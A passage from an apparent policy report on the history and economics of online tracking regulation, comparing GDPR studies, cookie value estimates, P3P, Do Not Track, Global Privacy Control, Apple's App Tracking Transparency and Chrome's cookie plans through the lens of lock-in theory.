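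Clicks and revenue fell immediately, but advertisers later raised their bids for the remaining users. The estimated overall loss of revenue was not statistically significant. The company also predicted purchases about as well as before. These results are weak evidence about behavioural advertising as a whole, because the revenue came from ads matched to keywords, which need less browsing history than ads for online shops a person has already visited.

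In other studies, it is hard to tell lost business from lost records. According to *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, a review in a Yale law journal (Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, 2026), Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver examined 1,084 online firms and found that recorded page views fell by 11.1% and recorded revenue by 13.3% after the GDPR. The true loss may be smaller, because customers who refuse tracking but still buy something can be missing from these records.

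### Apps and new firms

The largest estimate of harm comes from mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and halved the entry of new ones. In the paper's model of the app market, long-run consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what they pay, is about a third lower with the law than without it.

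Moradi and colleagues reply that many of the departing apps had few users and had not been updated for a long time. This is a good answer to the figure for exits but not to the figure for entry. The number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the study.

A better objection is that the study measures the effect of the whole GDPR, which also required developers to let users see, correct, delete and transfer their data. This work can be expensive for a small developer even if the app carries no ads. A rule that only restricted tracking might do much less damage. Moradi and colleagues cite a study which found that after Apple made apps ask permission to track, the number of apps in its store fell at first and then rose above its earlier level.

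Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture capitalists made fewer investments in new technology firms in the short run after the GDPR. Johnson and colleagues, citing this study, describe a fall in investment in EU technology firms. Investors may have abandoned these firms, or they may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

The results of longer studies look less alarming. Lefrere and colleagues (2025) compared news and media websites in the EU and the United States. They found that tracking initially fell on the EU sites relative to the American ones, but they found no significant effect on how much new content the sites produced or on social media engagement with it. Weak enforcement could explain part of this too, since a site that keeps tracking has little need to cut its output.

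### What a cookie is worth to a publisher

Publishers' main fear is that ads will earn much less without third-party cookies. In 2019 two Google researchers, Ravichandran and Korula, disabled these cookies for a randomly chosen group of users and measured the effect on publishers' revenue. Average revenue fell by 52%, and the median publisher lost 64% of its revenue.

The same year, Marotta, Abhishek and Acquisti analysed advertising sales at one large media company and found that cookies made little difference. Moradi and colleagues say that cookies raised the company's revenue by as little as 4%, while *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* (2023) reports the study's estimate as an 8% fall in ad prices without cookies. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, because Google sells advertising and Acquisti co-wrote both the study with the low estimate and the Yale review that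 favours it.

In *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* (2023), Laub, Miller and Skiera examined 42 million ad impressions (single showings of an ad) at 100 publishers and arrived at a figure in between. Moradi and colleagues cite a 2024 version in which publishers received 24% less for an ad without tracking. An earlier version apparently put the loss at 18%.

Suppose a publisher earns 100 from targeted ads when every visitor has a cookie. The table shows how much it loses if all visitors lose their cookies, and if only one in eight do, the same share as the 12.5% fall on the travel sites. It assumes that the visitors who lose their cookies were worth as much as the others.

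| Estimate | Loss if all visitors lose cookies | Loss if one in eight does |
|---|---|---|
| Marotta and colleagues, cookies add 4% | 4 | 0.5 |
| Marotta and colleagues, prices fall 8% | 8 | 1 |
| *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers*, earlier version | 18 | 2.3 |
| The same study, 2024 version | 24 | 3 |
| Google, average | 52 | 6.5 |
| Google, median publisher | 64 | 8 |

The range matters a great deal to a publisher facing a ban. Under a consent rule, if few visitors refuse, even Google's estimate implies only a single-digit percentage loss. The loss grows with the number who refuse, which helps explain why publishers care so much about the design of the consent banner.

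### Why the estimates differ

Google's random choice of users is a strength because it meant that the people with and without cookies were otherwise alike. But everyone outside the test group still had cookies, so advertisers could move their money to those people.

A shoe seller with a fixed budget might bid only for people known to be runners. If a few readers lose their cookies, the seller spends the money on other runners. The test records that the seller now pays nothing for those few readers, although publishers as a group have lost no money. If everyone's cookies disappeared, the seller might move some of the budget to ads beside articles about running, and some to search engines or social networks that can identify users by their accounts. The test can't measure how much of the budget publishers would still receive.

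It also counted only payments through Google's own platform. If Google pays a publisher less for a reader without a cookie, the publisher could offer the ad space to another exchange or sell it directly to an advertising agency.

The low estimates have different weaknesses. Marotta and colleagues compared ads that the company had sold with and without cookies, but the users who saw them may have differed in other ways. If people who block cookies tend to be richer, advertisers may pay well to reach them even without cookies, which would make cookies look less valuable than they are. A large media company may also have a well-known name and its own contracts with advertisers, which small sites lack. In Google's test, the median publisher lost more than the average, which would fit with smaller publishers depending more on cookies.

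Laub and colleagues covered more publishers and adjusted for differences between users, advertisers and publishers. This makes the comparison fairer but may leave out part of the loss. If the shoe seller stops bidding whenever it can't recognise the reader, the publisher loses its best customer, and comparing what the same advertiser pays with and without a cookie may miss this.

A small publisher that sells its space through Google could plausibly lose about half its ad revenue if it lost cookies while other sites kept theirs. That figure doesn't apply to a ban covering every site. *Economic Consequences of Online Tracking Restrictions* finds losses ranging from 6% to 65% across the literature, probably in large part because the studies measured different things.

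### Losses for one site and for all sites

Publishers as a group could even gain from a ban on tracking, though any one of them would be hurt by giving it up alone. Moradi and colleagues use the example of a golf magazine. Golf equipment companies once had to advertise in such magazines to find golfers. With tracking, they can reach the same people on a video site or in a podcast, so the magazine has lost its exclusive access to them. The Atlantic's editor had the same complaint.

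Without tracking, the shoe seller would have more reason to advertise beside the article about running injuries and less reason to advertise on the weather page. This fits Goldfarb and Tucker's finding that specialist sites lost little and general sites lost a lot. A ban on tracking would therefore probably move money between publishers, and general news sites could lose revenue.

Advertisers may also be buying targeted ads to keep up with their competitors. If one shoe seller buys them, the others have to buy them too or lose customers, and all of them could end up with the same sales and higher costs. Moradi and colleagues admit that there is little direct evidence of this for behavioural ads.

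The intermediaries between advertisers and publishers have clearly done well. The Justice Department's complaint said that Google kept, on average, more than 30% of the advertising money that passed through its products. The Guardian once found that it received only 30 pence of each pound that advertisers spent on its automated ads. A study of what publishers lose without cookies assumes these fees would stay the same, though a rule that weakened the intermediaries might reduce them.

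Late restrictions do the most harm to businesses that depend most on the old practice. In a 2025 paper on Apple's tracking prompt, Aridor, Che, Hollenbeck and others found that sales grew more slowly, but did not fall, at smaller sellers that relied heavily on Facebook ads. Other firms moved their advertising to different platforms and lost no revenue.

Most of these studies also leave out the benefits of privacy. Moradi and colleagues cite evidence that complaints about fraud fell after Apple introduced its prompt, and an experiment in which people who installed ad blockers regretted fewer purchases. They also dispute *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Privacy Regulation for Consumer Marketing* (Dubé, Bergemann and colleagues, 2024), which they say portrays privacy rules as paternalistic. In their view, people care about privacy but find it hard to act on their preferences because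 websites make refusal difficult.

### The missing early rule

All of these studies compare a late rule with no rule or with a weaker one. They can't show that lateness made regulation more expensive, because that would require comparing a late rule with an early one. No economist has been able to observe an online advertising market that developed under an effective early limit on tracking.

A rule has two kinds of cost. The first is lost revenue. If ads without cookies earn 24% less, a publisher forgoes that 24% whether the ban comes early or late. The second is the cost of conversion, such as replacing software, renegotiating contracts and closing firms that can't adapt, which acting early avoids. The cookie studies measure only the lost revenue. The figures on vendors and apps include some conversion costs, but mix them with the GDPR's other effects.

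An early rule might have reduced the 24 as well. If networks had spent twenty years improving contextual ads, the gap between the two kinds of advertising could be much smaller today. Less money might also have gone into online advertising, and fewer free websites might exist.

It is just as hard to tell how an early rule would have affected large firms. When the GDPR took effect, a cautious website could drop its small vendors and keep Google. In early 1996 no advertising network had anything like Google's reach, so websites could not have done the same. But if DoubleClick's Merriman was right that a ban would favour the biggest websites, an early rule might have strengthened them rather than a large advertising network.

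No one has yet observed a late ban across the whole web. *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox* (2026) found that 75% of websites still used conventional long-lived third-party cookies.

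## Privacy settings in browsers and phones

Most websites still use third-party cookies, but Safari and Firefox now protect their users against this kind of tracking by default. A browser or phone maker can restrict tracking for all its users without waiting for a law or persuading websites to cooperate. Companies have tried this since 2001. Some of their settings sent websites a request, while others withheld the identifier that tracking depends on. These attempts came at very different stages in the growth of online advertising, so they help show how much timing matters.

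### P3P and its false labels

In 2001 Microsoft adopted a default much closer to the one it had ignored in 1997. Internet Explorer 6 blocked third-party cookies unless the company setting them described its privacy practices in a machine-readable format called P3P (Platform for Privacy Preferences). The scheme resembled the certified cookies that Jaye had proposed in 1997, but had no certificates or auditors.

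Suppose the ad server in the earlier example tries to store the cookie containing 7301. With it, the server sends a "compact policy", a row of short codes that summarise what the company does with the data. PHY, for instance, means that the company collects information for locating a person in the physical world, and FIN means that it collects financial information. By default, Internet Explorer rejected a third-party cookie if it arrived without any codes or if its codes showed that the company collected identifying information without offering a choice.

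The browser could not check whether the codes were true. It also ignored codes it didn't recognise, and under the standard, leaving out a code meant that the company did not engage in the practice it described. A company could therefore get its cookies accepted by sending nonsense. In January 2002, Cranor (2002), a researcher who worked on the standard, wrote to a P3P mailing list criticising a proposal to send codes that would satisfy Internet Explorer plus an extra one that basically meant "just kidding". She warned that the FTC would probably treat this as deception.

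Many websites did something similar. In *Token Attempt*, Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010) collected compact policies from 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176 of them, including 21 of the 100 most visited sites. TRUSTe, the company that had handled complaints for the Network Advertising Initiative, had certified 134 of the sites with errors. Some of the errors were typing mistakes, and companies that ran many sites repeated the same error on each, so counting by domain name lowers the share of faulty policies from 34% to 24%. But thousands of sites used identical invalid policies that people had recommended as a way around Internet Explorer's blocking. Of the invalid policies, 98% left the site's cookies unblocked.

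Some large companies barely hid what they were doing. According to Microsoft's *Strict P3P Validation* (2013), YouTube and Facebook sent a policy that began "This is not a P3P policy!" Internet Explorer recognised none of the words as codes, so it accepted the cookies.

The FTC could probably have sued these companies for deception. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that consumers should be able to rely on P3P statements. Yet by 2010 the FTC had not brought a case over a machine-readable policy. In text/plain's *Cookie Controls, Revisited*, an engineer who had worked on Internet Explorer blames the collapse of P3P on fraudulent statements by major sites and on regulators who failed to act. Microsoft removed P3P from the Windows 10 version of Internet Explorer. Its new browser, Edge, accepted all cookies by default, so the failure of P3P left Microsoft's users with a weaker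 default than they had in 2001.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track replaced the codes with a single preference signal. Researchers proposed it in 2009, and the FTC's staff endorsed the idea in December 2010. If the reader turns it on, the browser adds the line "DNT: 1" to every request it sends. The browser still sends the ad server the cookie containing 7301, so the advertising company receives both the identifier and the request not to track, and decides which one to act on.

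All the major browsers eventually offered the Do Not Track setting (W3C, *Do Not Track and the GDPR*, 2018), but no law required companies to obey it. Congress never authorised the FTC to enforce it, according to Secure Privacy, which sells consent software. California required websites to disclose whether they honoured the signal, but they could comply by stating that they did not. *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the low adoption of Do Not Track to the lack of a legal duty to honour it.

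In September 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) formed a working group to agree on the details. The technical part was fairly easy. W3C's *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (2019) lets a browser send 1 for "do not track", 0 for "tracking allowed", or nothing if the user has not chosen. It also defines how a website can reply and how a user can make an exception for a particular site. But it does not specify what a company must do after receiving a 1.

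The group left that question to a second document, W3C's *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (2019), which lists practices that a company may claim to follow. Members found it much harder to agree on this document. Advertising companies were used to opt-outs that stopped targeted ads but let them keep collecting data, while privacy advocates wanted to limit the collection. The Digital Advertising Alliance left the group in 2013. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who took part, later argued that the advertising industry had no incentive to compromise, because it would be no worse off if the talks failed.

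The group also quarrelled over whether Do Not Track should be on by default. Microsoft turned it on for anyone who chose the express setup in Internet Explorer 10. The draft standard required users to choose the setting deliberately. On 7 September 2012 Roy Fielding, one of the standard's editors, changed Apache, a widely used program for running websites, so that it ignored the signal from this browser. He or a colleague disabled the change a month later, and Microsoft reversed its default in April 2015, according to PPC Land.

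Fielding was right that a signal a browser sends automatically doesn't show what its user wants. But the standard required a deliberate choice only for refusing tracking. Companies could go on tracking users who had expressed no preference, even though those users hadn't chosen to be tracked either. Since few people change a default, a signal that users must turn on themselves would affect very little advertising. Companies could afford to promise to honour Do Not Track only while hardly anyone used it, so Microsoft's default removed what little reason they had to cooperate.

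The working group closed in January 2019, citing a lack of deployment and no sign that companies planned to support the standard. Apple removed the setting from Safari two months later. So few people used it that the signal could help a company recognise their browsers by fingerprinting.

### Global Privacy Control and California's law

Global Privacy Control, which appeared in 2020, works almost exactly like Do Not Track. The browser adds one line to each request, telling the website not to sell or share the user's data. Unlike Do Not Track, the signal has legal force under the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018, which lets residents opt out of the sale of their personal information. Voters extended this right in 2020 to cover "sharing", which means passing data to another company for behavioural advertising across websites, even if no money changes hands.

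A website has to treat the signal as if the user had clicked its "Do Not Sell" link. If a reader with the signal on visits the shoe shop, the shop must also pass the refusal to the advertising companies whose code runs on its pages. It usually does this with a string of characters, much as European sites pass on consent. The refusal can therefore fail if either the shop or the ad server doesn't act on it.

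The law applies only to businesses above a certain size, and the 2020 amendments raised one of its thresholds from 50,000 consumers to 100,000. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) estimates that this change exempted about 24% of the companies previously covered, based on how many websites removed their opt-out links without replacing them.

The first important case came in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. Sephora had let other companies install tracking software on its website in return for services that helped it target customers. Those companies could record which eyeliner or prenatal vitamins a visitor put in her basket. The California Attorney General, Rob Bonta, treated this exchange as a sale of customers' data. He alleged that Sephora had not disclosed the sale, had ignored opt-out signals, and had failed to fix the problem within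 the 30 days the law then allowed.

Several studies have measured how many websites respect the signal:

| Date | Sites counted | Share that respected it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Sites with a "Do Not Sell" link | 12% |
| November 2022 | 2,429 sites with such a link | 9% |
| December 2023 | 3,226 sites that sell or share data and use opt-out strings | 44% |
| February 2024 | 3,402 sites of the same kind | 43% |
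| April 2024 | 3,566 sites of the same kind | 45% |

The November 2022 figure comes from *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back*, and Hausladen and colleagues report the others. Compliance probably rose after the Sephora case, but the table exaggerates the increase because the researchers changed which sites they counted. The later figures cover only sites that had installed the strings for passing on refusals, about a third of those that appeared to sell or share data. The other two-thirds may have complied in another way or not at all.

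A 2026 audit by webXray, a firm run by a former Google privacy engineer, was more critical. Its researchers visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a California internet address with the signal turned on. Google kept tracking in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%, according to CalMatters (2026). Overall, 55% of the sites set advertising cookies despite the opt-out, according to 404 Media's *Google, Microsoft, Meta All Tracking You Even When You Opt Out*.

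All three companies disputed the findings. Microsoft said that some of its cookies are necessary for operational purposes, and Google said that the audit was based on a misunderstanding of its products. A cookie alone does not prove that a company sold or shared data, so the percentages may overstate how often the companies broke the law. The finding about Meta is harder to dispute, because webXray reported that Meta's tracking code did not check for the signal.

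California has enforced the law more strictly since the Sephora case. By spring 2026 it had fined Disney $2.75 million, Healthline $1.55 million, Jam City $1.4 million and Tractor Supply $1.35 million in cases involving opt-out failures, according to AdExchanger's *What Regulators Talk About When They Talk About Ad Tech*. Its privacy agency also set up an audits division to test whether live websites obey the signal. Since January 2026 sites have had to confirm to users that they honoured an opt-out, though Grigsby (2026) complains in *GPC Opt Out* that many consent banners make this confirmation very confusing.

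The signal was still inconvenient for most people to use, because Firefox, Brave and DuckDuckGo offered it but Chrome and Safari did not. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required browsers to include it, citing concern that regulation was moving ahead of what was technically feasible. He signed a similar bill on 8 October 2025, according to EPIC's *California Enacts Privacy Law Allowing Residents to Protect Their Personal Data Online* (2025). The California State Assembly's analysis of the new bill lists Mozilla and Brave as supporters, and the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet as opponents. The version analysed also covered mobile operating systems, but the final law applies only to browsers.

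From 1 January 2027, section 1798.136 of the California Civil Code will require companies that make browsers to include an opt-out signal that is easy to find and configure, but they won't have to turn it on by default. In a survey reported in *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control*, 94% of participants said they would turn the signal on. Far fewer are likely to do so unless browsers ask them. In Europe, the Commission's Article 88b would have gone further than California by making such a signal binding for consent as well.

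### App Tracking Transparency

iPhones used to give every app on a phone the same advertising identifier, which allowed tracking across apps much as third-party cookies allow it across websites. If the reader had a running app and the shoe shop's app on the same phone, an advertising company with code in both could use the identifier to link the reader's activity in one to their activity in the other. People who objected had to find a setting to opt out.

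On 26 April 2021 Apple reversed this default with a feature called App Tracking Transparency. An app that wants the identifier must now show a prompt with two buttons, one to allow tracking and one labelled "Ask App Not to Track". If the user refuses, the phone withholds the identifier, whereas Do Not Track relied on advertising companies to honour the user's request. An app can still try to recognise the phone by fingerprinting, which Apple's rules forbid but its software cannot completely prevent.

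*Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) cites early figures from AppsFlyer, an advertising measurement company, showing that at least 41% of people agreed to tracking. AppsFlyer described this as much higher than the industry had expected. It is still far below the 90% that noyb says manipulative cookie banners can achieve, and it suggests that a majority may have refused.

In February 2022 Meta's finance chief, David Wehner, told investors that Apple's changes would reduce the company's revenue by about $10 billion that year, roughly a twelfth of its 2021 revenue. Meta had a reason to exaggerate, because it had campaigned against Apple's prompt, but it also had a legal duty not to mislead its shareholders. No privacy regulator had cost an advertising company nearly as much in a single year.

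### Chrome keeps the third-party cookie

Apple limited third-party cookies long before it limited tracking in apps. Safari blocked most of them from its first release in 2003, but allowed those from companies whose own websites the user had visited. Google bypassed this default, and in 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled Safari users about tracking. Firefox began blocking third-party tracking cookies by default in 2019, and Safari removed its remaining exceptions in 2020.

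Google announced in January 2020 that Chrome, the most widely used browser, would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. The Markup's *Is the Cookie Web Tracker Dying?* describes the first delay, and several more followed:

| Date | Google's plan for Chrome |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | End third-party cookies by 2022 |
| June 2021 | End them in 2023 |
| July 2022 | Begin ending them in the second half of 2024 |
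| January 2024 | Block them for 1% of users as a test |
| April 2024 | Begin ending them for everyone in early 2025 |
| July 2024 | Keep them, and let users make a choice |
| April 2025 | Keep them, without a new prompt asking users to choose |
| October 2025 | Retire most of the tools meant to replace them |

Safari and Firefox blocked the cookies, but Google wanted to give advertisers substitutes first, through a project it called Privacy Sandbox. In an early proposal, Chrome would have used each person's browsing to place them in a large group with similar interests, and shared only the group with advertisers. A technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation called this "a terrible idea" that replaced one form of surveillance with another. In a later version, Chrome picked a few topics, such as fitness or travel, from a person's recent browsing and shared those instead.

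Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began investigating Google's plan in January 2021 after complaints from publishers and advertising companies. If Chrome stopped sending the cookie containing 7301, a rival network could no longer tell that the person who read the article about running injuries had also visited the shoe shop. Google would lose this information on other companies' sites too, but it could still use what people did on Google Search and YouTube. The shoe seller might then move its advertising budget to Google. Google would also design the tools its rivals needed in place of cookies.

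In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to favour its own advertising business in designing the new tools, and not to remove third-party cookies until the CMA's competition concerns had been resolved. The CMA released Google from these commitments in October 2025 because Google no longer planned to remove the cookies.

The CMA therefore contributed to the delay, and when Google postponed the plan in April 2024, it cited the need to give the CMA time. But the CMA did not order Google to keep the cookies, and Google itself abandoned the plan. Both the delay and the competition problem arose because Google sold advertising as well as making the browser. It wanted a substitute for cookies before removing them, and regulators had good reason to distrust any substitute it designed.

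### What made the difference

Timing does not explain these results. P3P failed even though it arrived just after the dot-com crash, when online advertising was weak. App Tracking Transparency took effect almost immediately, although by then advertising funded some of the world's largest companies.

Legal force explains part of the difference. Do Not Track and Global Privacy Control send websites much the same request in much the same way, but California can fine companies for ignoring Global Privacy Control. The threat of a fine led many sites to comply, though not all. P3P suggests that a law achieves little if nobody enforces it.

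Apple got a faster result because it withheld the identifier instead of asking companies to ignore it. Microsoft had also chosen protective defaults in 2001 and 2012, but both depended on the honesty or cooperation of tracking companies.

Google could have blocked third-party cookies in Chrome just as easily. The obvious difference is that Apple earns most of its money from devices and services, while Google earns most of its money from advertising. Mozilla fits this explanation a little less well, because most of its income comes from Google, which pays to be the default search engine in Firefox. But search ads depend mainly on what a person has just typed, so blocking third-party cookies did not directly threaten that income.

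The best-supported conclusion is that an entrenched practice can change quickly when one company controls the default, can enforce it in its own product, and does not depend on the revenue it cuts off. Only a few companies have been in this position, so the evidence is thin. Apple's change was quick but expensive for Meta and the small sellers that relied on its ads, because they had built their businesses on an identifier that Apple had supplied.

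### The competition objection

Relying on a company such as Apple to set privacy rules lets it write rules for its competitors. Apple defines "tracking" as following people across other companies' apps and websites, so its use of data from its own services does not count. Apple also sells advertising, and Kollnig and colleagues cite a report that its privacy changes brought that business a windfall.

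France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in 2025 over its tracking prompt. Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising* accepts the prompt's aim but objects to its design. The prompt did not meet the French legal standard for consent, so apps that carried targeted ads had to show their own consent request as well. Users therefore had to agree twice to allow tracking, but only had to refuse once to block it. Apple did not ask users of its own apps for consent until its next major software release, and then asked only once. Small publishers suffered most because, unlike Meta and Google, they had little data of their own to use instead.

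The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple €98.6 million. *Apple fined €98m in Italy for abusive app-tracking rules* (Ferrari and Hirst, 2025) reports that Apple said it would appeal. The authority held that Apple could have protected users equally well with a single request. The French data protection authority had also advised that small changes would satisfy the law without weakening the prompt. These findings count against Apple's design much more than against the idea of a protective default.

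The remedy in Germany may go further. The German cartel office had examined the prompt since 2022 and found that Apple gave its own apps more favourable consent requests than other apps, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Apple To Change App Data Consent Rules, German Regulator Says* (2026). It closed the case in August 2026 by making Apple's promises binding. Apple will remove "possibly discouraging symbols and wording", and apps will have more room to explain why they want to show personalised ads. They can also combine Apple's request with their own, according to Tsai (2026), *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*. The word "tracking" will disappear from the prompt, and the changes will also apply in some other European countries, according to Rechsteiner (2026), *Apple ändert App-Tracking-Abfrage nach Druck des deutschen Bundeskartellamts*.

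Dachwitz (2026), in *Apple muss Tracking-Schutz anpassen*, expects longer and more complicated requests as a result. Reuter (2026), in the commentary *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design* on the same site, argues that the cartel office has weakened users' protection, after a case that German newspaper publishers helped bring. The experiments with cookie banners support this worry, because apps that earn money from tracking will now have more influence over how the requests look.

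The cartel office had a real inconsistency to correct. Nick Heer, a writer quoted by Tsai, points out that Apple put the option to refuse at the top of the prompt for other companies' apps but at the bottom of the prompt for its own ads. But the authority could have removed this advantage by requiring Apple to make its own prompt equally discouraging. Competition law protects rivals from unequal treatment, and either weakening the stricter prompt or strengthening the weaker one would achieve that.

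A privacy law could set the same terms for everyone. California's browser law moves toward this by covering every browser maker and letting the state's privacy agency write detailed rules. But it doesn't fully solve the competition problem. According to AdExchanger, privacy lawyer Alan Chapell warns that the opt-out signal could harm competition if browsers turn it on by default. When users refuse to let companies pass their data to one another, a company that already has plenty of its own data is harmed less.

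## What the cases show about early rules and lock-in

Apple cut back an established form of tracking within months, while the European Union has been trying since 2017 to replace a consent banner that hardly anyone likes. Economists and political scientists use the theory of lock-in to explain why some arrangements outlast the reasons for them. The theory explains part of this history well, but it can also lead readers to mistake a conflict of interest for an accident.

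### How a small lead becomes permanent

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, asked why keyboards still use a layout from the 1870s. Christopher Sholes had rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal typebars from jamming. By the 1890s other manufacturers had found other ways to prevent jams, and some sold machines with a more sensible layout, but they switched to QWERTY anyway.

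David's explanation starts with touch typing, which typists first developed on QWERTY machines in the late 1880s. Touch typing created three conditions for lock-in. First, a typist's skill was useful only on machines with the layout they had learned. Second, each new QWERTY typist gave employers another reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave typists another reason to learn the layout. Third, retraining typists was expensive while moving the keys was cheap, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

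*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models this idea. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive in random order. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone gains more from a technology that many others have already chosen.

Suppose buyers choose between two technologies, A and B. Each buyer gets 10 from the one she prefers and 7 from the other, plus 0.5 for each earlier buyer of the one she picks. At first everyone picks their favourite. If chance puts A ahead by seven buyers, even those who prefer B do better with A, because the lead adds 3.5 and their preference is worth only 3. From then on everyone buys A, whether or not it is the better technology. A subsidy of just over 0.5 would persuade those who prefer B to buy it when A's lead is seven, but the subsidy would have to exceed 47 if the lead were 100.

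That is the economic case for acting early. But Arthur assumes that nobody can manipulate the competition, whereas Netscape chose its cookie default and could have changed it at any time.

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) argues that political institutions may be even more prone to lock-in than markets. People learn how a law works, much as typists learned a keyboard, and build organisations around it. A company can make money by selling a better product, but nobody can make money that way from a better law. Politicians also tend to think about the next election, and political institutions usually make existing rules hard to change.

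Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, adds that regulators often learn about a technology only as companies put it to use, and its growing use also gives those companies the power to block new rules. An industry's political power depends on its money, how many votes it can deliver, where those votes are, and how much the public sympathises with it. European news publishers have far less money than Google but a more sympathetic case, which may help explain why they had so much influence in the fight over the preference signal.

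### Was the better design really better?

Liebowitz and Margolis argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that many supposed cases of lock-in involve no inefficiency. An early choice may last without doing harm, or it may turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen at the time. They count it as a failure only when people passed up a better alternative that they knew about and whose benefits would have exceeded the cost of adopting it.

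*Path Dependence* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1998) argues that the famous examples fail this test. David had relied on US Navy experiments showing that typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. Dvorak had supervised those experiments, and other tests found little or no advantage. In another favourite example, video recorders, Betamax had a two-year head start, but buyers left it for VHS because the tapes ran longer. Many people still believe that Betamax was the superior format.

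David (1997) replied in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that this classification is of little use to historians and misleading for policy. Pierson argues more narrowly that even if markets correct their mistakes, laws have no similar mechanism. Liebowitz and Margolis partly agree, calling themselves "less sanguine" about law that develops from earlier law. But they also cite a study of American state laws on limited liability companies, in which the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard.

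Netscape's decision to accept third-party cookies was excusable in 1994, when few people had thought about profiling. It was harder to excuse after February 1996, when a public draft described the danger and a remedy that required only changing a setting. Even so, it is hard to prove that the default was inefficient in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense. One would have to show that the privacy people lost was worth more than the advertising income companies gained, and no study has measured both.

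Tracking differs from QWERTY more basically in who would gain from a switch. If David was right about QWERTY, nearly everyone would gain from switching keyboards together, and people keep the layout only because they can't coordinate. Advertising networks would be worse off after a switch away from tracking, and they kept it going because it made them money rather than because they couldn't coordinate.

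### A practice, a law and a compliance industry

Three different things have persisted in online advertising, and each has its own causes.

The first is the business practice of tracking people with third-party cookies unless they object. The cookie's technical format fits David's theory closely. To adopt the format in the 2000 standard, websites would have had to send cookies in both the old and new formats for years, with little to gain. Browser makers had no reason to support a format that few websites used. Similarly, new railway lines have nearly always copied the track width of the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred another, according to *Path Dependence*, an entry in an encyclopedia of economic history.

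The default setting fits the theory much less well. A browser maker can refuse third-party cookies without waiting for anyone else, and Safari refused most of them from 2003. The need for coordination kept the format in place, but the default lasted in other browsers mainly because their makers chose to keep it.

The European legal requirement that each website obtain consent for itself has also persisted. A browser maker can't repeal it. Replacing it involves the Commission, the Parliament and the national governments, so opponents of a change need to win over only one of them. Pierson's account fits well here, because this procedure protects the existing rule even when nobody defends the rule's results.

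Finally, some firms make their money from compliance. Consent management companies, which supply the banners, have an obvious reason to oppose a binding browser signal, though the evidence of lobbying by Google and the publishers is much stronger.

### Ten cases compared

The table covers the main attempts to limit tracking. "Dependence" means how much the industry's revenue already relied on the practice when the rule arrived.

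| Rule | Dependence | Binding? | Who controlled the default | What persisted | What it took to change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection directive, 1995 | None | Yes, but hardly enforced against cookies | Browser makers | Its general principles | A new law, the GDPR, built on them |
| IETF cookie standard, 1997 | Low but growing fast | No | Netscape and Microsoft | Third-party cookies on by default | Apple and Mozilla changed their own browsers |
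| COPPA, 1998 | Probably low | Yes | Websites, subject to parental consent | Age limit of 13; actual-knowledge test | Only Congress can change them, and it has not |
| NAI principles, 2000 | Moderate | Only on members | Advertising networks | Tracking unless the user opts out | State laws gave some opt-outs legal force |
| P3P in Internet Explorer, 2001 | Moderate | Only through deception law, which the FTC did not use | Microsoft | Tracking, behind false labels | Microsoft abandoned P3P |
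| EU cookie rules, 2002 and 2009 | High by 2009 | Yes, but weakly enforced for a decade | Websites, through their banners | A separate request on every site | Fines improved the banner; no law has replaced it |
| Do Not Track, from 2009 | High | No | Browser makers, but advertisers could ignore the signal | Tracking | Legal backing for a similar signal |
| Global Privacy Control, 2020 | High | Yes, in California and some other states | Browser makers | Tracking of people who leave it off | California will require browsers to offer it from 2027 |
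| Chrome's plan to end third-party cookies, 2020 | High | No | Google | Third-party cookies | Nothing so far |
| App Tracking Transparency, 2021 | High | Yes, through Apple's control of the phone | Apple | Easier terms for Apple's own apps | Competition cases |

Three of these rules arrived before much money depended on tracking. The IETF had no power over browser makers, and European regulators hardly applied the 1995 directive to cookies. COPPA was the only one of the three that combined a legal duty with an agency that enforced it, and the only one that quickly changed how large websites behaved, though many of those sites barred children instead of protecting them.

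The most abrupt change, by contrast, came very late, when Apple began withholding its advertising identifier in 2021.

### What made rules work or fail

At least five things could explain these results: the rules came too late, they lacked legal force, regulators did not enforce them, lawmakers relied too much on individual consent, or the companies in control earned money from tracking. Some pairs of cases differ mainly in one respect, which helps separate these explanations.

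Most companies ignored Do Not Track, but many obey Global Privacy Control. The clearest difference between the two is that Global Privacy Control has legal force. It also came a decade later, when California already required companies to offer an opt-out.

The French fines over cookie banners are a cleaner test of enforcement. The cookie law, Google's product and its reasons to want consent were the same before and after January 2022, but Google made refusing cookies easy only when fines made ignoring the law expensive.

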